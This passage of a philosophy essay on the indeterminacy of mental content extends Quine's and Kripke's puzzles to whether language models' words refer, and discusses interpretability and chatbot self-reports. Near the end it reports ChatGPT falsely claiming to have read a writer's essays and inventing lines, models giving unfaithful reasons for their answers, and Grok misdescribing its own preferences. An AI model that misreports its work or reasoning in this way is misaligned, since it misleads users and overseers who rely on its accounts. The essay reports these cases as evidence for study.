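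It is also implausible that the duplicates have no beliefs. Pautz imagines that his own duplicate sees a tomato, says inwardly "That's a round tomato" and agrees when somebody else says it. The duplicate is also hungry, imagines food and looks for some. Pautz thinks that nobody who understood the words "belief" and "desire" would deny that the duplicate believes a tomato is there and wants food. The duplicate also believes that he has this belief and this desire, and Pautz sees no reason to deny that he knows this, since he is not right by accident. So the duplicate knows his own mind in the ordinary way. If Horgan and Graham's theory is true, he is wrong only when he adds that his thoughts are determinate.

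Horgan and Graham's best reply is that they have evidence their duplicates lack. A being physically just like us but with no sensations would still say "That hurts", but we can still tell when we are in pain, because we have the pain itself as evidence. Similarly, Horgan could say that his duplicate has only the words and images, while he also has the experience of thinking about rabbits. Smithies's view that an experience can justify a belief about itself supports this reply. Treating the experience, rather than the judgment, as the evidence also changes the odds. On Horgan and Graham's theory, nobody with indeterminate thoughts would have that experience, so the probability of having it if one's thoughts were indeterminate is zero.

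This reply is consistent, and Pautz's argument does not show that Horgan lacks such evidence. But Horgan needs to be able to appeal to that evidence. Everyone who has been in severe pain agrees that it exists, whereas a third of the philosophers who gave an answer at Santa Cruz denied that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. Robert Wilson could not find such a character in his thinking, but he was still sure that he had been thinking about Bush. If people who find no special experience are equally sure what they are thinking about, their certainty comes from something else, and Horgan's may come from the same source.

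Even a thinker who did find the experience would also need to know that it rules out rabbit stages. The probability of zero comes from a disputed theory of experience, on which it does rule them out. Determinacy would then be a conclusion from that theory, so it could hardly be "just obvious".

Pautz's duplicates don't raise a problem for the view that causes fix content, because they have the same causal history as we do. But a brain that came into existence in a vat by accident, and has never had any contact with rabbits, does raise the problem. According to a causal theory, its states are not about rabbits, although it could go through exactly the same processes as the brain of someone who insists that they mean rabbits. A causal theory may still be true, but this insistence is not evidence that the right causes are present.

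### Does the illusion need a definite content?

Many philosophers think the claim that felt determinacy is an illusion must defeat itself. Someone under the illusion of determinately meaning rabbits has to believe something in particular, or there would be nothing for them to be wrong about. So if there is no fact about what anyone believes, there can't be illusions either.

Boghossian turned a worry of this kind into an argument against the view that nothing means anything. He sketched it in a 1989 paper on rule-following and developed it a year later in "The Status of Content". People who don't believe in witches can say that every sentence calling somebody a witch is false. Suppose someone similarly says that every sentence of the form "S means that p" is false. It follows that no sentence means anything. But a sentence has to mean something to be false, so this person has called certain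 sentences false while implying that they are not false.

The person might retreat to saying that sentences about meaning are neither true nor false because they don't state facts, as some philosophers say of "Stealing is wrong". Boghossian argues that this fails too. If calling a sentence true were only a way of repeating it, any meaningful statement could be true. So anyone who says that some meaningful statements cannot be true or false has to treat truth as a real property that those statements cannot have. But if truth is a real property, there must be a fact about whether a given sentence has it. That fact depends on what the sentence means, so the person cannot also hold that there are no facts about meaning.

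Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replies that such arguments assume what they set out to prove. The simplest of them is that anyone who says there are no beliefs must believe that there are none. But that person rejects the word "belief" for every mental state, including their own, and would describe their state in the terms of whatever theory replaces talk of beliefs. Devitt answers Boghossian's first argument in the same way. Someone who denies meaning need not call any sentence false. They can instead say that a sentence has some other defect, perhaps something like conflict with the evidence, and their new theory would define this defect without mentioning truth or meaning.

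Devitt thinks that people have beliefs, and he says that nobody has come close to providing the replacement theory. He thinks this makes the denial of meaning implausible but not incoherent. He seems right, but this is a weak defence of the denial because it relies on supporters being able to state their view in a vocabulary that nobody has invented.

Quine and Davidson's followers don't need this defence if they claim only that a thought has several equally good interpretations, which is very different from claiming that it has no content. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field asks whether people before Newton used "heavier than" for having greater mass or for having greater weight. Even if there is no answer, someone who said that an anvil was heavier than the feather beside it said something true, because it is true on both readings. The two readings give different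 answers about which is heavier if we compare a two-kilogram ball on the Moon with a one-kilogram ball on Earth, because the ball on the Moon has twice the mass but only about a third of the weight.

A belief in determinacy can be false on every interpretation, just as the remark about the anvil is true on every interpretation. If Quine is right, the belief "Only one interpretation of my word 'rabbit' is correct" is false on the usual interpretation. A proxy function never changes whether a sentence is true, so the belief is false on the rival interpretations too. The person who holds it is mistaken, even though no fact settles which objects it is about. The same reply could also answer Horgan and Graham if they object that duplicates with indeterminate thoughts could not believe anything definite enough to be false.

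In later work (2015), Boghossian also separates the two claims. He writes that the conclusion that nobody means anything looks self-refuting, and he defends the weaker conclusion that what we mean is indeterminate *if* only natural facts, such as physical facts and facts about how people use words, determine it. He grants that we seem to need a determinate language to state the problem. Kripke avoided this difficulty by asking about the past. If nothing made it the case that I meant plus by "+" yesterday, and nothing relevant has happened since, then nothing makes it the case that I mean plus today.

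A philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *Davidson and Indeterminacy of Truth Conditions* holds that Davidson's version of indeterminacy inevitably collapses into "a radical skepticism about meaning", though he or she doubts that interpretation leaves as much open as Davidson supposed. The skepticism charge has some force against Quine's claim about whole sentences. On Quine's view, two translation manuals may translate a sentence in ways that nobody would call equivalent, so one translation could be true and the other false. If this happened to the sentence "Thought is indeterminate", it would be neither true nor false by Field's rule, and Quine could not properly assert it. The answer to the self-refutation charge is therefore more secure for the claim that reference is indeterminate than for the claim that whole beliefs are.

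### Ross on formal reasoning

The American philosopher James Ross argued in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992) that formal reasoning, at least, has to be determinate. One example of such reasoning is the argument "If Flopsy is out, the hutch is empty. Flopsy is out. So the hutch is empty." Its form never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever sentences we put into it. Ross thought that people who reason like this are really using that form, not another that happens to agree with it in the cases they meet. Otherwise, he argued, nobody would ever reason validly, including philosophers who argue for indeterminacy. He also thought that no physical process could settle which form a thinker was using, so he concluded that such thinking is not wholly physical.

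Proxy functions don't threaten this kind of reasoning, because they don't reinterpret words such as "if" and "not". A problem like the one about quus might, because we could invent a rule of inference that agrees with the ordinary one for every argument short enough for a human to follow but permits mistakes in longer ones.

Suppose that no fact settles which of these rules people use. Every argument that anyone can follow, including the arguments for indeterminacy, is still good by either rule. We lose the idea that a thinker is committed to one rule for all arguments, however long. Ross would answer that there is no real reasoning without such a commitment. But an argument establishes its conclusion if its premises could not be true without the conclusion being true. It doesn't matter whether the person who gives the argument would also have followed the right rule in a proof that takes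 a thousand years to read.

Boghossian raises a puzzle for anyone who is confident that people mean plus and that natural facts make it so. He asks us to suppose that people mean plus if their dispositions to answer fit addition for all the numbers they can handle. Answers that fit quus would also fit addition for those numbers, so someone who gave them would count as meaning plus. They could mean quus only by giving answers that fit neither function, which is absurd. So no human being could mean quus by a basic symbol. Boghossian thinks this needs an explanation, because quus is a perfectly good function and everything about our answers fits it.

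One proposed explanation, which goes back to David Lewis, is that our words refer to natural things unless something prevents it, and plus is a more natural function than quus. Boghossian objects that it is unclear what "natural" means for a function, unless it means whatever would solve this problem. His objection leaves supporters of plus without an explanation of why we mean it, but that does not prove that nobody does.

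### Can people make their own thoughts determinate?

The debunking argument assumes that whether a thought is determinate doesn't depend on whether people judge it to be. But people's judgments about their thoughts might help make those thoughts determinate. If enough people judge that a hat is fashionable, they can hardly be wrong, because their judgments make it fashionable. If content worked like this, felt determinacy would rarely occur without determinacy, so the second probability in the odds would be low and the impression would be good evidence.

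Angela Mendelovici's theory leads in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that the phenomenal character of thought is too thin to supply all the contents people attribute to themselves, and that the richer contents are derived. Her 2018 book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* explains derived content by self-ascription. Somebody who thinks that Bob is a bachelor may have little in mind at the time. But if they are disposed to accept, on reflection, that by "bachelor" they mean an unmarried man, they count as representing Bob as an unmarried man. Pautz's hunter, Elmer, would accept that by "rabbit" he means a whole animal that lasts for years, and on a theory of this kind, his readiness to accept this could help to make it true.

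On Mendelovici's theory, derived representation is not real intentionality, so even if Elmer takes himself to mean whole animals, that does not make his thought strictly about them.

A more general difficulty is the threat of a regress. Boghossian raised it against Crispin Wright's suggestion that facts about content consist in the judgments people would make about it under ideal conditions. Judgments about colour might settle which things are blue, because something else could give those judgments their content. But the judgment "I mean rabbits" can settle what I mean only if it already has a content. If another judgment gives it that content, the same question arises about that judgment, and so on without end. In Elmer's case, a follower of Quine would ask what makes "a whole animal that lasts for years" determinate.

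Mendelovici can stop the regress because, in her theory, self-ascriptions ultimately depend on contents of experience that nobody has to ascribe. Kriegel stops it at a similar point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a mental state without phenomenal character has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about people's experience and whatever else might be relevant. The content ultimately comes from the interpreter's own experience.

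Both theories therefore assume that some experiences have contents of their own. They can make thought determinate only if those contents are definite, so they cannot be used to show that the contents are definite. They also limit what self-interpretation can achieve. If the experience of thinking is as thin as Mendelovici believes, Elmer's self-ascription can exclude rabbit stages only if some other experience of his already presents animals as lasting through time.

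People's dispositions to interpret themselves can also conflict. Before the aircraft arrived, the islander Edwin was disposed to say that "ave" meant a flying thing if he first saw the aircraft in the air, and that it meant a bird if he first found the aircraft on the ground. If nothing besides these dispositions could settle which he meant, then it was not settled, though he would have felt sure that he meant one thing.

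Self-interpretation can do more to fix what a thought is about when some contents are already definite. Once Dennett's imaginary tribe had learned some chemistry, they could decide that "glug" would mean methane and no other gas. If "methane" has a definite content, that decision helped give their later thoughts about glug a definite content too. This doesn't lead to a regress, because the tribe used one word to settle the meaning of another. But Quine's question is about all their words together, including "methane".

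## What each verdict implies for judging human and AI thought

Quine's question about all of a speaker's words together applies equally to a machine that produces words. A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Companies then train it further, partly on people's rankings of its responses, to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Suppose someone describes tracks in the snow to a chatbot and it answers, "A rabbit probably made them." Does "rabbit" in this answer mean rabbits?

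One common reason for denying that an AI model thinks is that nothing in the model singles out one interpretation of its words. This is a *double standard* if human states also fit several interpretations and the critic excuses them. Treating people and machines differently is not a double standard if they differ in a relevant way, but then the critic's argument depends on that difference, not on the number of interpretations.

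### Jennifer Aniston cells and two kinds of bat

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities in such different worlds that they have no concepts in common. By an unlikely coincidence, their languages have the same number of words, and those words follow one another with the same probabilities. If we respell one vocabulary to match the other, their texts look alike. A model that learned only these probabilities could not tell which world a word was about. Nissani concludes that models cannot understand language, "unlike humans", who learn concepts along with words. Nissani cites, as evidence that people have concepts, brain cells that respond selectively to a single subject, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston.

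But a cell that responds to rabbits also responds to rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts. Nissani assumes that human concepts have definite contents and asks what could fix them only in the model's case. The story also leaves out where the text came from. If origins matter to meaning, a model that learned from people on Earth produces words about things on Earth, even if nothing inside it reveals this, just as Burge's thinkers could not tell from the inside whether they were thinking about water.

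Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a word means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so when a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is "no fact of the matter" about what "bat" means.

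On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita's intention is about the animal because she has one concept that means the animal and another that means the equipment, and the first explains what she says. They object that a model represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers, which allow infinitely many interpretations. But Sita's concepts do too, if a proxy function can reinterpret them. Without a theory of what gives her concepts their content, Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold the model to a test that they do not apply to her.

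They also argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the first step. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) explains that the model then adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words, which can separate "racket" in a passage about tennis from "racket" meaning noise. A model can therefore register everyday differences in meaning. It still cannot rule out Quine's alternatives, but neither can Sita unless something besides her concepts rules them out for her.

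### Consciousness as the difference

Horgan, Tienson and Pitt think a thought is about rabbits because of what it is like to think it. Lennon defends a strict form of this view, on which nobody can think a given thought without having a certain kind of experience. It implies that if a chatbot has no experiences, it has no thoughts about rabbits, however well it answers questions about them.

This conclusion also requires the premise that the chatbot is not conscious. The number of interpretations its states allow is not evidence for that premise, because on this view the physical states of a human brain also allow several interpretations. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that to infer a system's conscious states from its computations, we might need scientific theories of how such processes give rise to consciousness.

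Tying thought to experience also does not exclude machines by definition. Lennon recalls David Lewis's Martian, who feels pain as we do but has a different kind of body. A theory that identified pain with a human brain state would wrongly exclude the Martian, but a theory based on experience would allow for both the Martian and a conscious machine, provided the machine had the right kind of experience. On Pitt's view, a machine that had sensations but no experience of thinking would have no thoughts.

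Even if the chatbot has no thoughts, its sentence might mean something. If conscious people have given the English word "rabbit" a definite meaning, a machine could perhaps produce the word with that meaning, as a printing press does.

### Words with a history

Much of the current debate is about whether models can borrow meaning in this way. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may be able to. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she learned the name from people who used it for him. The words in a model's training text have similar histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for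 the model's own words to refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention. They quote Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Millière and Buckner report two answers to this kind of objection. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because it makes the model continue past usage. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention.

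Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement for people too. A speaker who says "tennis bat" by mistake for "tennis racket" has used the word "bat" without intending to. They also describe a doctor who accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm," a message intended for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient, it would be bizarre to insist that the message only seemed to mean something. The slip of the tongue is better evidence that a word can have its usual meaning when nobody intended to use it, because the doctor did intend the words in their ordinary senses, though for someone else.

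Stone and Stojnić conclude that a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot has no mind. They leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise argues that a model's output could be meaningful even if the model has no contentful mental states, because what words mean depends on a language that already exists.

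Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from a similar idea and raise a difficulty for it. Millière and Buckner report their observation that models seem to invent names, for example when a model names parts of a picture it has drawn with typed characters. The model can't borrow a new name's reference from earlier users, because there are none. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we can credit a model with the intention to name something if that is the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

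*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) goes much further and argues that ChatGPT understands questions and has beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever start with observations, such as ChatGPT telling someone that Paris is the capital of France, and expect theories of meaning to accommodate them. Horgan treats the determinacy of human thought in much the same way, and his approach has the same weakness. We can observe that ChatGPT gave a true and useful answer, but the answer would also be true on a rival interpretation of "Paris".

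Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, put less weight on reference. Millière and Buckner explain that, on this view, words such as "justice" get their meanings from their connections with other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern of connections can fit different subjects. For example, the rules for "and" also describe an electrical switch that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. This is a good objection, but a critic could also make it about patterns in a brain.

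None of these proposals by itself gives "rabbit" content that excludes rabbit stages. The history that connects the chatbot's word to rabbits also connects it to their stages, as White observed of causal theories in general. If some further fact about that history excludes the stages, a model that borrows the word's reference borrows the exclusion too. So if history fixes reference and models can borrow that reference, the chatbot's word is as determinate as ours.

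Use might still separate people from models. People chase rabbits and count them, whereas a model that handles only text just produces sentences about them. Millière and Buckner point out that an influential theory by Ned Block requires concepts to connect perception with action, and that such a model does not straightforwardly connect the two. A model that took in pictures and controlled a robot would come closer to meeting Block's requirement.

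### Looking for a rabbit inside the model

Chalmers wants researchers to find out what AI systems believe and want by examining their internal workings, a project he calls *propositional interpretability*. He proposes a "thought log" with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". To avoid disputes about minds, he counts even a thermostat as representing the temperature and having a goal, in a broad sense.

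Researchers would ask what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Chalmers describes a 2024 study that found that a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet was connected with the Golden Gate Bridge. Text about the bridge and pictures of it triggered the pattern, and amplifying the pattern made Claude talk obsessively about the bridge. Other bridges could also trigger the pattern, so even its everyday content was somewhat unclear.

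If researchers found a similar pattern that responded to rabbits but not to hares, that would be good evidence that it represented rabbits rather than hares. But it would not rule out that the pattern represented rabbit stages. Amplifying the pattern would not settle this either, because it would only make the model produce the word "rabbit" more often, and we would still not know whether that word referred to rabbits or rabbit stages.

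Training might give such a pattern a function, as evolution may have given one to a frog's eye. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that training on human preferences can select internal states for carrying information about the world, not just about words. A model could then misrepresent something by going into the wrong state. But White's objection to evolutionary accounts of content would also apply to training.

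A thought log would therefore be no more determinate than the English words in it, but it could still be useful, as Davidson's comparison with temperature scales suggests. An engineer who reads "Goal: I win this game of chess" wants to know whether the system is trying to win or lose, and every correct interpretation preserves that difference.

### When nobody's content is determinate

If Quine is right about people and felt determinacy is an illusion, we cannot deny that the chatbot's word has meaning just because several interpretations fit it, since the same is true of everyone's words. Dennett similarly treated people and machines alike when he denied that either has original intentionality.

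But it does not follow that the chatbot's word means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence. Someone could interpret the trail in many ways, but it means nothing. Similarly, we can record the warmth of the air in Fahrenheit or Celsius, but that is no reason to think the number seven has a temperature.

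A person differs from the trail because we can predict what they will say and do next by interpreting their words. A chatbot resembles a person in this respect. If we ask it how many legs a rabbit has, we expect it to answer four if we interpret its "rabbit" as referring to rabbits, and two if we interpret it as referring to sparrows. Followers of Davidson or Dennett can count such successful predictions as evidence of content, but they need many of them and a reason to think that we could not predict the answers just as well without attributing content.

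### More and less determinate

Pautz raised a graded view on which beliefs are determinate only where sensory experience fixes their content. On this view, people and machines could differ in how much of their thought is determinate. If a model had no sensory experience, its beliefs about tomatoes would be roughly as indeterminate as people's beliefs about electrons. The difference in determinacy between the model and people would be greatest for beliefs about things people can see, and much smaller for beliefs about arithmetic.

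Human thought need not always be more determinate than a model's. A model that has learned from modern physics texts can distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, so its word "mass" may be more determinate than Newton's was. In other cases a model may be more confused than a person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a model mixed up information about two people with that name, its states would resemble Fred's thoughts about Charley.

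It can also be unsettled whether a system believes something, even if we know what the belief would be. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when it had to complete "Rome has a tower called ...", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". There may be no fact about whether this model believed that the tower was in Rome. Chalmers compares models whose answers vary with the prompt to people who lack a definite belief about a question. The survey participants who argued for both sides of the surveillance issue may also have lacked a definite belief about it.

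### What chatbots report about themselves

We can't rely on a model's own account of what it believes or means, because chatbots can be badly wrong about themselves. Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and it attributed lines to her that she had not written.

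Models also misdescribe how they reach their answers. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that models often give false reasons for their answers when they write out their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people do something similar when they explain a choice by citing a plausible cause.

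In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) tested whether four models could say how they would have answered a question in a different conversation. He asked each model for its favourite animal in ten new conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answered "octopus" every time, and Gemini did so seven times.

He then started 12 new conversations by asking for the model's *second*-favourite animal, and the answer was again the octopus in 11 of them. When he then asked for the favourite, the models chose crows, ravens or the crow family in 8 of the 12 conversations. In ten conversations he also asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if asked for its favourite first, and every answer was no or probably not. Grok answered that the crow was its "genuine, consistent #1" and that it would choose the octopus zero per cent of the time, although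 it had chosen the octopus in all ten earlier conversations.

Grok was wrong about what it would have answered, but it may not have had a settled preference to be wrong about. Its answers depended on which question came first. Once it had named the octopus as its second favourite, it had to choose another animal as its favourite to be consistent. Edwin's account of "ave" similarly depended on where he first saw the aircraft, and the order of the questions affected what students reported about tuition fees. Schwitzgebel did not give people the same test, so his results don't show that models know themselves less well than people do.

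Schwitzgebel considers Chalmers's suggestion that a user may be talking to a different interlocutor in each conversation, in which case the one in this conversation may really have preferred crows. He replies that if the first question brought this interlocutor into existence, it should have answered that it would not have existed had he asked a different first question.

In 2025, Anthropic also tested whether models can detect a concept that researchers have planted in the models' internal activity. A correct report is better evidence of self-knowledge than a plausible explanation, because the researchers know what they planted. But if they planted a pattern they had labelled "rabbit" and the model reported thinking about rabbits, this would suggest only that the model could detect the pattern, not that the pattern represented rabbits rather than rabbit stages.

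### A chatbot that insists it means rabbits

Suppose the chatbot adds, "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, and not rabbit stages." If its words have their English meanings, this sentence is true on every correct interpretation, as Ann's sentence about Flopsy was. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence is as meaningless as the rest of the chatbot's output. We would expect the chatbot to produce it in either case, because it has learned from the writing of people who say such things. So the sentence does not show whether the chatbot means rabbits, or whether it means anything.

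The debunking argument and the reply to Searle both suggest that the same doubt applies to people. Horgan can still appeal to his experience of thinking, but he can't give other people this evidence by reporting it, because Pautz's duplicates would make the same report. A conscious machine might also have such evidence, and would have the same difficulty convincing us.

We have more reason to trust people than chatbots when they report everyday distinctions in their own thinking. If Abigail says she was wondering about a truck or a car, and not a van, we can take her seriously partly because people have described some of their own decisions better than well-informed observers could. ChatGPT's claim to have read Guinzburg's essays and Grok's claim about crows give us less reason to trust what chatbots report about themselves, though both examples are from 2025 and models have changed since.

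Researchers can check a model's reports more directly than Abigail's. If a model reported that it was thinking about a truck, they could look for separate patterns for trucks and vans, see which was active, and alter it to see whether the report changed. This could show that the report was accurate in the everyday sense, but not that the model was thinking about a truck rather than its proxy. No similar test on Abigail's brain could show this about her either.
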